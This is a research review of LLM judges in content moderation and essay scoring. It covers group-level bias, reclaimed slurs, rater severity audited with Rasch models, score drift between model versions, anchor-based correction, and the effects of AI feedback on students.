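| Mistral's moderation service | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Perspective API | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.42 | 0.81 |

The systems differ in which groups they protect, not only in how strict they are. OpenAI's moderation service has the lowest score for "woke people" but the second highest for Christians. If the systems differed only in strictness, their order would be the same in both columns.

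For 98 of the 125 groups, the standard deviation of the seven systems' average scores was above 0.2. The systems agreed most about sentences containing severe slurs. Average scores were highest for groups defined by sexual orientation (0.82), race (0.79) and gender (0.77), and lowest for those defined by education (0.56) or a special interest, such as animal rights activists (0.50).

Scores from different systems can't be compared directly, because each system has its own scale. Mistral's service appeared to flag sentences that scored above about 0.63, and OpenAI's those above about 0.40, so a post that scored 0.5 would be allowed by Mistral's service and flagged by OpenAI's. The general-purpose LLMs gave a yes-or-no verdict as well as a score, and the score at which "no" turned into "yes" varied by group. For Mistral Large, it was about 0.4 for Christians and above 0.6 for slurs against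 Black people. A platform that sets one threshold on the scores could therefore get different results from one that uses the verdicts.

Unequal scores can be fair. The researchers deliberately gave the LLMs no definition of hate speech, and many definitions cover race and religion but not political opinions or hobbies. A low score for "woke people" may reflect such a definition. The results are stronger evidence that platforms must write their own rules than that any one system is biased. The LLMs are about two years old, and newer ones may agree more.

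### What template sentences leave out

Template sentences allow clean comparisons because they leave out almost everything that makes real posts hard to judge, such as earlier conversation, images, sarcasm and coded language. Few real posts follow a pattern like "All [group] are [insult]", so the gap measured on templates is a poor estimate of the gap on a platform.

Identity swaps also leave out language that applies to only one group. Another 132 HateCheck templates name a group but don't exist in all seven versions, and 81 of those test reclaimed slurs. Some of the most unequal treatment may involve this kind of language.

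The number of misses also depends on how many similar templates the test contains. Nine of Hy4's 32 misses on women were altered spellings, and Hy4 tended to miss a sentence and its altered spelling together. The confidence intervals treat templates as independent, so they are probably somewhat too narrow. A platform could get a more relevant estimate by swapping groups in its own posts and having people check that the new versions still make sense before testing with them.

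### Reclaimed slurs

A reclaimed slur is an insult that members of the targeted group use among themselves, often to express pride or friendship. Reclaimed slurs can make a judge look biased in a simple comparison. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of HateCheck's harmless statements about Black people and no more than 3.6% of those about any other group. On identical templates, the excess for Black people was smaller, at 3.6 points, because 8 of the 13 wrongly flagged statements about them contained reclaimed slurs. The swap test makes the comparison fairer, but people who use those words would still have their posts removed.

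Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested for unequal treatment using 300 social media posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, a homophobic slur and a sexist one. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post, and about 59% of the posts counted as reclaimed use. The study covered four general-purpose models (including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1), four moderation systems, and Perspective API.

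Agreement with the community's labels was poor, with Cohen's kappa ranging from −0.10 to 0.30 across all three slurs. A judge that called every post reclaimed would have been right 59% of the time, and only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation system did better, both with a longer prompt. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post as harmful. It was built to screen requests to chatbots, so this result is more a reason not to use it for social media than evidence of a design fault.

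The systems agreed with the labels least on the n-word, a slur that Black communities have reclaimed. Nearly every kappa was zero or negative, which is worrying because it means almost none of the systems did better than chance. With only 100 posts, a kappa near zero has a margin of error of about ±0.2, so the small differences between systems on this slur mean little.

Part of the disagreement comes from differences in the instructions. The annotators were told to suppose that the author belonged to the group, while the basic prompt told the models nothing about the author. The longer prompt did tell the models to assume this, but it also added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use, a list of contexts and a new role for the model. With the longer prompt, F1 scores for detecting reclaimed use rose by 0.11 to 0.27 for four systems and fell for Llama 3.1 and WildChat. The experiment therefore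 doesn't isolate the effect of stating the author's identity, and it did not test the effect of stating the author's purpose. A cleaner test would add only one sentence about the author to the basic prompt.

The researchers made a different change to Google's ShieldGemma, one of the four systems that improved. They added a line to its policy saying that reclaimed language was allowed. Its F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but largely because it became more lenient overall. The average probability it gave of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the n-word, the drops were almost equal, at 0.15 and 0.13, so the new line barely helped the model distinguish reclaimed uses of that word from derogatory ones.

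### Two kinds of gap in marks

A difference between groups' average marks is not evidence of bias, because the groups' work may differ in quality. Suppose examiners give one group an average of 66 and another 58, and a judge gives them 64 and 60. Relative to the examiners' marks, the judge's are on average 2 marks too low for the first group and 2 too high for the second, even though the first group still has the higher average.

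A judge may mark one group more generously than another for reasons that have nothing to do with group membership. If it tends to give marks near the middle of the scale (central tendency), it will be generous to any group with weaker work and harsh to any group with stronger work. Comparing students who received the same human mark allows for this, but the result is still ambiguous if those marks are noisy or very coarse.

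In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) tested an LLM judge on 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, with 1,100 essays from each of 11 first languages. The judge was Google's Gemma 3 27B, which Gayed had trained further on 480 other essays with human scores. It scored the essays from 0 to 5, but the human scores were available only in three bands (low, medium and high).

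Within each band, the model gave higher scores to writers whose first language was German, French, Italian or Spanish than to those whose first language was Japanese, Korean or Chinese. The average gap was 0.33 points for medium-band essays, 0.30 for high-band ones and 0.21 for low-band ones. The number of training essays from each language group did not explain the gap.

Overall agreement with the human raters was similar for the two groups. The model put 76.5% of German speakers' essays and 79.1% of Japanese speakers' essays in the same band as the raters did. But among essays the raters placed in the high band, it agreed on 86% of those by German speakers and only 52% of those by Japanese speakers. The model's lower scores for Japanese speakers made it more accurate on their weak and medium essays and less accurate on their best ones, and these effects roughly cancelled out in the overall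 agreement rate.

Gayed offers two explanations. The model may penalise features of writing that are typical of some first languages, or the human bands may be too broad to show real differences in quality. The high band covers human scores from 4 to 5, and German speakers' essays may be nearer the top of that range.

Gayed's tables give some support to the second explanation. If broad bands were the cause, languages with a larger share of strong essays should also get higher scores within each band, and they do. The rank correlation between a language's share of high-band essays and its average offset within bands is about 0.96. But a bias against features of weaker English could produce the same pattern, so the correlation does not rule out bias in the model. The raters' original scores, or a second blind marking, could settle the question.

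### Whether models recognise who wrote an essay

A judge might also guess a student's background from the writing. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o about 5,600 essays by American school students. In separate sessions, they asked it to guess the writer's gender, to guess whether the writer was a native English speaker, and to score the essay from 1 to 6.

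GPT-4o guessed the writer's gender for only 8% of the essays, and about 92% of those guesses were right. It guessed language background for nearly all the essays, with an average accuracy of 82% across six topics, but always answering "native" would have averaged 92%. The best evidence that it could recognise non-native writers comes from the topic where they wrote a quarter of the essays. Its accuracy there was 86%, compared with 75% for always answering "native".

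Gender made little difference to scoring errors. When GPT-4o had correctly guessed a writer's language background, its average error was about 0.21 points larger for non-native writers than for native ones. When it had not guessed correctly, its errors were slightly smaller for non-native writers.

This does not show that recognising non-native writers caused the larger errors. GPT-4o probably recognised the writers whose English had the most mistakes, and their essays may have been harder to score. A larger error can also be in the student's favour. The paper cites a 2023 study by Yancey and colleagues that found no significant difference in GPT-4's scoring by gender or first language.

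### Changing the style or the name

Rewriting the same answer avoids the problem of comparing different students. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote 60 good answers, 20 each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They then rewrote each one with grammar errors, in informal language, and in phrasing typical of non-native speakers. The prompt told two models to mark only the content and not to penalise grammar, style or non-standard English. The essays still lost marks, on a scale from 1 to 10:

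| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | −1.90 | −1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | −1.35 | −0.90 |
| Grammar errors | −0.60 | −0.30 |

Marks in mathematics and programming barely changed. The only statistically significant drop was in mathematics, where Qwen marked answers with non-native phrasing 0.4 points lower. A model can check that x = 4 however the student explains it, but the content of an essay is harder to separate from its wording.

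For the same reason, some of the essay penalty may be legitimate. Slang can make an argument less precise, and the study did not test whether examiners would also mark the rewritten essays down. The researchers also imitated non-native writing instead of using real students' work, and they did not test a particular dialect such as African American English. The result is good evidence that telling a model to ignore style is not enough, but weaker evidence of how many marks real students would lose.

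When the essay stays the same and only the student's name or stated background changes, a consistent difference in marks is hard to defend. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), a review of the risks of LLMs in education, describes an experiment by Warr in which ChatGPT 3.5 scored identical writing attributed to eighth-grade students of different races, social classes and types of school. The scores changed with the student's profile. In *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), ChatGPT gave a third-grade essay a higher score when the prompt attributed it to a "White" student than to a "Black" one. This demonstration used only one essay, so the difference could be due to chance, and ChatGPT 3.5 is too old for its results to reveal much about current models.

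*Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (2025) examines written feedback, but its larger design would also work for marks. It pairs each of 600 essays with three descriptions of its author, for example as Emily, as Alex with neutral pronouns, or as a boy. A separate experiment swaps gendered words within the essays. Using both methods matters because a judge might ignore the name in a prompt but react differently to a story if it is about a mother instead of a father.

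Research outside education suggests caution about any single cue. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes an experiment by Vohra and Ravikiran on hiring, lending and medical triage in which only the applicant's name changed. None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, one would expect about two to look significant by chance. Asking the model to rank applicants instead of rating them affected the results about as much as changing the names did.

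The same paper describes work by Tonneau and colleagues, who used 14.8 million prompts to compare different ways of signalling membership of the same group. The size and direction of the apparent bias depended on the cue. A judge that shows no bias when only names are changed could therefore still react to dialect or a stated background. Removing names before marking doesn't solve this for schools, because the student's way of writing remains.

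## Audits of severity, halo and change between versions

Exam boards that employ more than one examiner have to watch for differences in severity, and researchers in educational measurement have developed statistical audits to detect them. Some of these researchers have run the same audits on LLM judges and found large differences in severity that a correlation with human marks cannot show.

### How exam boards audit human raters

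In a chapter of the Council of Europe's *Reference Supplement to the Manual for Relating Language Examinations* (2009), Thomas Eckes analysed marks from a German test for foreign learners. Eighteen trained raters had scored 307 essays on a four-level scale. Two of them, raters 13 and 03, had 21 essays in common. Their marks correlated at 0.66, but they chose the same level for only five essays. Rater 03 gave the higher mark on the other 16, and rater 03's marks averaged about one level higher across all 21. A student's result could therefore depend on which of the two marked the essay. Close agreement can also mislead, because two equally lenient raters will agree while both giving marks that are too high.

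The usual tool for separating a rater's severity from the quality of the work is the many-facet Rasch model, which dates from 1989:

log(Pₙᵢⱼₖ / Pₙᵢⱼ₍ₖ₋₁₎) = θₙ − δᵢ − αⱼ − τₖ

- Pₙᵢⱼₖ is the probability that rater j gives essay n level k on criterion i, and Pₙᵢⱼ₍ₖ₋₁₎ is the probability of the level just below.
- θₙ is the quality of the essay.
- δᵢ is the difficulty of the criterion.
- αⱼ is the severity of the rater.
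- τₖ is the difficulty of reaching level k from the level below.

The terms are all measured in logits. Suppose an essay is equally likely to get a 3 or a 4 from a rater with a severity of 0. With a rater whose severity is 1, the odds of a 4 against a 3 fall from 1 to e⁻¹, or 0.37, so if that rater gives the essay a 3 or a 4, the chance of a 4 is only 27%.

Human raters seldom all mark the same essays, so the model has to compare them through the essays they share. In the German data, two raters marked each essay, and an extra rater marked two essays from each colleague's pile to link all the raters. LLM judges can all score every essay several times, so their average marks are enough to show which judge is harshest. The model is still useful for examining what remains after accounting for severity.

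*Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Jiao, Song and Lee, 2025) used the Rasch model to compare ten LLMs with two human raters, all scoring 120 texts by 30 students of Chinese. On overall scores, eight of the ten LLMs were stricter than both humans. Gemini 2.0 was the strictest, with a severity of 1.25 logits, compared with −0.20 and −0.81 for the humans. Thirty students is a small sample, and *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (2025) found the opposite, with an LLM more lenient than the human raters.

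### Twelve judges on the same essays

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) is the most thorough audit of LLM essay judges so far. Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Eleven of them also scored 1,400 English essays from the ASAP collection. Each model scored each essay three times. The study took about 110,000 model calls and cost about $460.

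Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and main analyses before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. But the plan was added to a public registry only after collection, so the evidence for its date comes from Sunkavalli's own records.

An ENEM essay receives up to 200 points on each of five criteria, for a total of 1,000. These are the results for five of the judges, where the typical error is again the root-mean-square error:

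| Judge | Average difference from human score | Correlation with human scores | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | 183 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 | 165 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | 216 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 | 216 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | 243 |

Llama 3.3 was the most lenient judge and Sonnet 4.6 the harshest, 219 points apart, yet all 12 correlations lay between 0.47 and 0.56. Sonnet 4.6 gave the average essay 149 points less than Llama 4 did, although the two had the same correlation. A school that compared only their correlations would miss this difference.

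The human scores came from websites that correct practice essays, and nobody recorded who gave them, so it is uncertain whether Sonnet 4.6 is 189 points too harsh by the standards of official ENEM examiners. The 219-point gap between judges does not depend on the human scores.

On the English essays, the harshest and most lenient judges differed by 15–33% of the mark range, depending on the essay set. The average marks of the two trained human raters differed by at most 1%. This comparison probably understates how much human raters differ, because it uses only one pair of human averages per set. In the German data, raters 13 and 03 differed by about a third of the range. In *Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments*, Eckes also found that trained raters differed strongly in severity, although each was fairly consistent.

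A judge's severity also depends on the task and the prompt. Llama 3.3 was slightly generous on ENEM essays but scored the English ones lower than the human raters did, by an average of 19% of the mark range. When Sunkavalli reworded the rubrics, the judges' order of severity changed little for the Portuguese rubric (a Kendall rank correlation of 0.89) but much more for the English one (0.56). A correction measured on one exam may therefore not work on another.

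In one of the planned tests, Sunkavalli checked whether correcting for severity would change which judges agree best with humans. Sunkavalli estimated each judge's offset on half the essays, subtracted it from the scores on the other half and ranked the judges by QWK before and after the correction. Sixteen pairs of judges swapped places, but the largest swap involved a QWK difference of 0.029, and chance alone could produce differences up to 0.107. The test could have missed any effect smaller than 0.107, so severity may still distort such rankings slightly.

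### New versions, new marks

The audit included five pairs of older and newer models from the same developer. All five changes shifted the average ENEM score by more than chance would explain:

| Change of model | Shift in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

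The differences had no consistent direction, even within one model family. If a school marked one year's essays with Sonnet 4.5 and the next year's with Sonnet 4.6, the second year's students would score 133 points lower than equally good students from the first year, or about three-quarters of the standard deviation of the human scores.

A newer model can score essays more harshly without getting worse at ranking them. Between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, agreement with human scores (QWK) fell from 0.36 to 0.25, while correlation with those scores rose slightly, from 0.51 to 0.53. Most of the fall in agreement is therefore probably due to harsher scoring.

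QWK clearly changed in four of the five pairs, contrary to Sunkavalli's prediction of "silent drift", in which severity would shift while QWK stayed the same. A school that tracked QWK would probably notice a large shift, but it could not tell from QWK whether the new version was harsher or more lenient, or by how much.

All the judges ran on Amazon's cloud service, and the study cannot separate the effect of a change in the model from that of a change in the software that serves it. For a school that rents a model, the distinction hardly matters, because the marks change either way. The school may also be unable to keep the old version. Sunkavalli lost access to Sonnet 4 partway through the study, after the provider classed it as a legacy model.

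### Repetition makes scores stable

Asking a judge to score an essay several times and averaging the results is a common way to reduce noise. Educational measurement describes the benefit with a dependability coefficient:

φ(k) = σ²(essay) / (σ²(essay) + σ²(repeat) / k)

Here σ²(essay) is the variance in scores due to differences between essays, σ²(repeat) is the variance when the same judge scores the same essay again, and k is the number of scores averaged. In the ENEM data these variances were about 13,700 and 1,900, which gives a φ of 0.88 for one score and 0.96 for three. Nine of the 12 judges reached 0.80 with a single score, and the other three reached it with two.

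This formula does not include severity, and averaging a hundred of Sonnet 4.6's scores would not remove its 189-point offset. Differences in severity accounted for 17% of the total variation in scores, disagreements between judges over particular essays for 14%, and random variation between repeats for only 8%.

In the planned test of accuracy, the best judge came closer to the human marks than a second trained rater did on only one of the four English essay sets, even with repeated scoring. On one of the others, its typical error was 3.5 marks, compared with 1.9 between the two humans. Depending on the judge, between 38% and 100% of the variation that repetition averages out came from Sunkavalli's chosen temperature of 0.7 and was therefore avoidable.

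### Halo, and a finding that reversed

A judge shows a halo effect when its overall impression of an essay shapes scores that should be separate, such as those for grammar and argument. Good writers tend to do well on both, so a correlation between the two scores can't show a halo effect. Sunkavalli used the Rasch model to predict each score from the essay's quality, the judge's severity and the criterion's difficulty. If a judge's grammar scores tend to be higher than predicted on the same essays where its argument scores are, that suggests a halo effect.

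In the planned comparison, the residuals correlated at 0.26 on average for the LLM judges and at 0.15 for the human raters. This difference just exceeded the 0.10 margin Sunkavalli had set in advance, which suggested that LLMs have a stronger halo effect. But the LLM figure came from the Portuguese essays, while the human figure came from two sets of English essays with different criteria.

Sunkavalli then had the judges score the same English essays on the same criteria as the human raters, and the result reversed:

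| | Median judge | First human rater | Second human rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Essay set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.59 |

The second comparison is fairer, but it does not prove that LLMs have the weaker halo. The human raters' figures were between 0 and 0.26 when Sunkavalli fitted the model to their scores alone, and rose to between 0.36 and 0.59 when the LLM judges' scores were included. A measure that changes this much with how it is calculated is a poor basis for ranking people against models. Sunkavalli ran the check only after seeing the first result, and treats the question as unresolved.

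Scoring each criterion in a separate call reduced the halo in five of six cheap judges and roughly halved the median across the six, from 0.31 to 0.16. For ENEM, this takes five calls per essay instead of one. The lower correlation could partly come from independent random variation in the five calls, so a school should also check that the separate scores match human scores on each criterion more closely than scores from a single call do.

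### Correcting an offset with anchor essays

The obvious remedy for severity is to have people mark a sample of essays, called anchors, and compare the judge's scores with theirs. Suppose the pass mark is 600 and a school has five anchors:

| Essay | Human score | Judge's score | After adding 120 | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 400 | 520 | +120 |
| B | 480 | 480 | 600 | +120 |
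| C | 600 | 440 | 560 | −40 |
| D | 720 | 520 | 640 | −80 |
| E | 800 | 560 | 680 | −120 |

The human average is 600 and the judge's is 480, so the school adds 120 points to every score. Before the correction, all five essays failed, including three that should have passed. Afterwards, D and E correctly pass, but B passes wrongly and C still fails when it should pass.

The judge's scores span too narrow a range, so adding a constant to all of them makes the weakest essays' marks too high, though they were right before, and still leaves the strongest essay's mark too low. Stretching the scores could reduce this error. The judge also ranks B above C, while the human ranks C above B, and no adjustment that preserves the judge's order can fix that.

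Sunkavalli's tests on real essays, which were not part of the original plan, show the same limits. Without correction, the judges' typical error on ENEM averaged 191 points. A constant correction reduced it to 167 with 10 anchor essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. Stretching the scores as well, using 100 anchors, reduced it to 154. Most of the reduction therefore came from the first few dozen essays, and most of the error remained.

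Correction can also change which judge looks best. A judge's typical error squared equals its offset squared plus the square of the error that would remain without the offset. For Sonnet 4.6, that remaining error is √(243² − 189²), or about 153 points, the smallest of the 12. Llama 3.3 has almost no offset, so its error stays at about 180, the largest of the 12. The harshest judge may therefore be a reasonable choice for a school with anchors, though a bad one otherwise. A low squared error can also result from cautious, bunched marks, so the school would need to check their spread too.

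With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite failed 56% of all the essays despite their passing human scores. Correcting its offset with 100 anchors cut this to 10%, but it then wrongly passed another 16%. About one essay in four was still misclassified, so Sunkavalli concludes that none of the judges is fit to make pass-or-fail decisions unassisted.

Whether a constant correction favours weak writers depends on the exam. On ENEM, the judges' scores were on average 62 points too high for the weakest fifth of essays and 216 too low for the strongest, but chance errors in the human scores exaggerate this pattern. For the English essays, Sunkavalli avoided this problem by sorting the essays by one rater's marks and comparing the judges' marks with the other rater's. In two of the four sets, the judges' marks were clearly compressed, like those of the OpRaise models. Another set showed no such pattern,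 and in the last the judges were harsher on the weaker essays.

The errors that remain may also occur on different pieces of work from those that people disagree about. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted separate Rasch models to human ratings and to those of 17 small LLMs, using 1,600 news summaries. They then measured how far each summary's ratings differed from the Rasch model's predictions. For the larger LLMs, estimates of summary quality had a rank correlation of 0.69 with those of expert raters, but the correlation for how hard the summaries were to rate was only 0.09. If the same is true of essays, sending the ones that people find hard to a human marker would miss many of the judge's mistakes.

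### Watching for the next change

A school can also use anchors to detect a change in the judge, by scoring the same essays with the old and new versions and testing whether the average difference is zero. Using the same essays keeps differences in essay quality from affecting the comparison. In Sunkavalli's data, the change in a single essay's score had a standard deviation of 47 to 104 points, depending on the pair of versions. With 20 essays, the average change has a standard error of about 11 to 23 points, which is small enough to detect a shift of 133 points but often too large to detect one of 19.

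Simulations with the real scores confirmed this. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time, but detecting the 19-point shift between the Opus versions took about 100. A school should therefore decide how large a shift would matter before choosing the number of essays. It should also save the old version's scores, in case the provider withdraws the model.

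After a shift, the school has to measure the offset again. Sunkavalli used 100 anchors for each version to correct a false 133-point decline between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6. The remaining difference was almost zero on average and within 13 points of zero in 95% of simulated cases.

### Overall scores and separate traits

A judge can be about right overall but much too harsh on one criterion. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, tested five freely downloadable models on three collections of essays. ASAP 2.0 has about 24,700 essays by American pupils, each with one overall score from 1 to 6. ELLIPSE has about 6,500 essays by learners of English, each with six separate scores from 1 to 5. DREsS has about 8,500 essays, mostly by learners of English, each with three separate scores.

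The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, had a QWK of 0.60 on the overall scores and was only 0.05 points too harsh. On ELLIPSE it did about as well on cohesion, with a QWK of 0.57 and an offset of −0.12. But it marked grammar 1.04 points too low, with a QWK of 0.20. The prompt did not say the writers were learners, so the model may have held them to the standard of native speakers.

Each trait therefore needs its own correction. The average offset over the six ELLIPSE traits was −0.66. Adding 0.66 to every score would leave grammar scores 0.38 points too low and cohesion scores 0.54 points too high, so students would get misleading advice about their strengths.

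The prompt also mattered. Giving the model the full rubric instead of only the scale raised its QWK on overall scores from 0.53 to 0.60 and reduced its harshness from 0.39 points to 0.05. But on ELLIPSE, its average QWK was lower with the full rubric (0.24) than with a list of trait names (0.32). A school that edits its prompt should therefore measure the offsets again, as it would after changing models.

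Kucia and colleagues also calculated how many human-marked essays it takes to detect an offset, meaning that its 95% confidence interval excludes zero. The number is roughly (1.96 × s / b)², where b is the offset and s is the standard deviation of the errors. With an s of 0.8, detecting an offset of 1.04 would take three essays, while detecting one of 0.05 would take nearly 1,000. In their data, five essays, the smallest number they tried, were enough to detect the offset in grammar scores. For the overall score with the full rubric, it took 515 essays in one part of ASAP 2.0 and 1,460 in the other.

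They recommend estimating and correcting offsets from small human-marked samples, but they did not test the correction. Detecting an offset takes fewer essays than measuring it. With five essays and a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.36 points. That is enough to show that the model is harsh on grammar, but not to decide whether to add 0.7 or 1.4 points to its scores. Sunkavalli's 30 to 100 anchors are a safer guide to sample size.

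### The same audit for moderation

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, have done part of such an audit for hate speech. They built on *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020), in which human annotators answered ten questions about each comment, from whether it was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. A Rasch model combined the answers into one scale of hatefulness and estimated how readily each annotator called comments hateful.

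Nine LLMs answered the same questions about 70 comments that had each received more than 200 human annotations. All nine called comments hateful more readily than the median human did. The models differed in this tendency by up to 1.09 logits. Llama 3.3 70B's odds of choosing the answer that rated a comment as more hateful, out of two adjacent answers, were about three times GPT-5.4's. Across 33 models, the more capable ones tended to call comments hateful less readily.

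The LLMs' severity varied between questions, which a single severity figure hid. They were especially likely to label a comment hate speech, but mostly less likely than expected to say that it dehumanised a group or called for violence or genocide. For one comment about violence against disabled people, 75% of the human annotators saw a call for genocide, compared with 11% of the LLMs. A platform with separate rules on hate and on violent threats would need to measure the judge's severity under each.

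On a larger set of 5,990 comments, severity also varied with the group discussed. All nine models rated comments about Muslims as hateful more readily than their general severity predicted, and most did so less readily for comments about gay people. Unlike a swap test, this analysis compares different comments about each group, so some of the gap may come from differences in the comments' content.

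This study is the closest published counterpart to Sunkavalli's audit, but it leaves out much of what a platform would need to know. Each model rated each comment once, and the study did not test whether updates shifted severity. The human ratings came from survey annotators answering research questions, while a platform needs to compare its judge with trained moderators applying the platform's rules.

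In a full audit, several moderators and several judges would label the same posts under each rule. Each judge would label the posts more than once, and new versions would label them again. The choice of posts would matter more than in marking. At the 2.7% violation rate found on Bluesky, a random sample of 20 posts would usually contain one violation or none. Posts that every judge flags or every judge permits are also little help in comparing the judges' strictness. The anchors should therefore include many borderline posts, with a separate random sample to estimate how many false alarms the judge would raise across the platform.

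## Written feedback and what students make of it

Statistics such as severity and QWK compare scores, so they cannot measure the quality of written comments. A judge might give an essay the right mark and still tell its writer to fix the wrong paragraph.

Experts have to check comments against the essays to judge whether they are accurate and specific, ideally without knowing who wrote the comments. Surveys and interviews can show whether students trust the comments, and successive drafts can show whether students act on them. To learn whether comments improve students' writing or knowledge, researchers have to randomly assign students to different kinds of feedback and compare how they perform afterwards.

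Readers can easily mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another. In *Students' Perceptions to a Large Language Model's Generated Feedback and Scores* (2025), students described an LLM's comments on their argumentation essays as mostly useful and accurate. But the researchers had not yet compared the comments with a human grader's, and thought they had arrived too late to improve the students' writing much.

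### The quality of the comments

*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 354 students in an introductory economics course at an American university. The students wrote essays on topics such as market failure, received comments from one of 11 teaching assistants, then revised their drafts. For half the students, the teaching assistants saw suggestions from an LLM. For each rubric item, the LLM highlighted the relevant sentences, judged whether the essay met the item and drafted a comment, which the teaching assistant could use, edit or discard. For the other half, the teaching assistants wrote comments without the LLM but had the same rubric and a bank of past comments. The two groups swapped for the second assignment.

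| | Assistants with AI suggestions | Assistants alone |
|---|---|---|
| Words of feedback per essay | 286 | 157 |
| Accurate comments | 97.6% | 96.0% |
| Comments the student could act on | 89% | 76% |
| Comments that guided without giving the answer | 93% | 82% |
| Comments with a supportive tone | 97% | 81% |

GPT-4.1 rated the comments. Two researchers also labelled a sample without knowing which group each comment came from, and its ratings closely matched theirs (kappas of 0.79 to 0.91). The accuracy figures amount to roughly one inaccurate comment for every four essays with AI suggestions and one for every three without.

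These figures are for comments that a person had already checked. The assistants' final decisions matched 89% of the LLM's judgements about whether an essay met a rubric item, so they changed about four of the 35 judgements per essay. Some of those changes may have been matters of opinion, but students who received the unchecked suggestions would probably have seen more mistakes.

One student had confused a fall in demand with a fall in the quantity demanded. An assistant working without AI stated the correct answer, while the AI-assisted comment asked the student to explain the difference and suggested drawing a graph. Another assistant working without AI told a student to consider "the solutions discussed in class", which could apply to almost any essay. The AI-assisted comment asked about the price of insulin, the student's own example. The researchers chose these pairs to illustrate the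 differences, but people do write generic comments too, especially when they have many essays to grade.

Unchecked comments have done worse in earlier research. Lu and colleagues cite a study in which students who did not know who wrote each comment rejected more than 40% of AI comments on their academic writing, but fewer than 20% of their instructors'. In another, 30% of ChatGPT's algebra hints failed a quality check. Lu and colleagues also report that LLMs tend to concentrate on grammar and syntax, while experts address the ideas. These figures are a poor guide to the error rates of current models, because students may reject correct comments and many of these studies used older models.

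Rating comments one at a time also doesn't assess whether the feedback addresses the essay's most important problems. Many accurate comments on individual sentences are little help to a student whose argument doesn't answer the question. *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing* (2026) examines comments on single paragraphs and notes that teachers also comment on the essay as a whole.

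Too much feedback can have a similar effect. OpRaise found that human markers' feedback on its psychology essays averaged 100–200 words, while the models' feedback was 3 to 8 times longer. Some focus group participants preferred the longer version because it was more detailed, but others said it might put them off. A school can easily ask for shorter comments, though what gets left out then depends on the model.

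When the AI and human feedback were the same length, participants struggled to tell them apart. This is good evidence that the models can imitate the style of a marker's comments, but much weaker evidence that the comments are equally good, because a fluent comment can be wrong about the essay and a reader would have to check the text to notice.

### Whether students write better

Trials usually report effect sizes as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) describes a trial by Meyer and colleagues in which 459 Grade 10 students wrote argumentative essays in English, a foreign language for them. Some revised with an LLM's feedback and others with only a general instruction to revise. The feedback improved the revisions by a d of 0.19, which puts the average student who received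 it ahead of about 58% of those who did not.

Students rated the feedback as more useful than the general instruction by a d of 1.19, about six times the effect on their writing. They also reported more motivation for future writing tasks (d = 0.36) and more positive emotions (d = 0.34). A survey alone would therefore have greatly overstated how much the feedback helped.

An expert's comments are harder to beat than a general instruction. In a trial with 269 trainee teachers in Germany, ChatGPT's feedback improved the trainees' writing more than an expert's did, and they spent longer reading it, according to *LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It* (2025). But the expert had written static comments that did not respond to each trainee's text, so the trial mainly shows the value of tailored feedback, which a teacher who reads each essay can also provide.

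*How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback* (Kaliisa, Misiejuk and colleagues, 2025) combined 41 studies covering 4,813 students. Students who received AI feedback did slightly better than those who received human feedback, with a Hedges' g of 0.25 (g is a version of d adjusted for small samples). The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.11 to 0.60, so the difference could be due to chance. The result doesn't show that the two kinds of feedback are equally effective, because the interval includes both a small disadvantage for AI and an advantage larger than most classroom interventions achieve.

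Automated feedback also had some success before LLMs. ASCD's *How effective is AI in giving writing feedback* describes a 2023 meta-analysis by Fleckenstein and colleagues, which covered 20 studies of automated writing tools with 2,800 students and found a medium-sized effect on revisions or later tasks. A school that already uses an older tool would therefore want to know how much an LLM adds.

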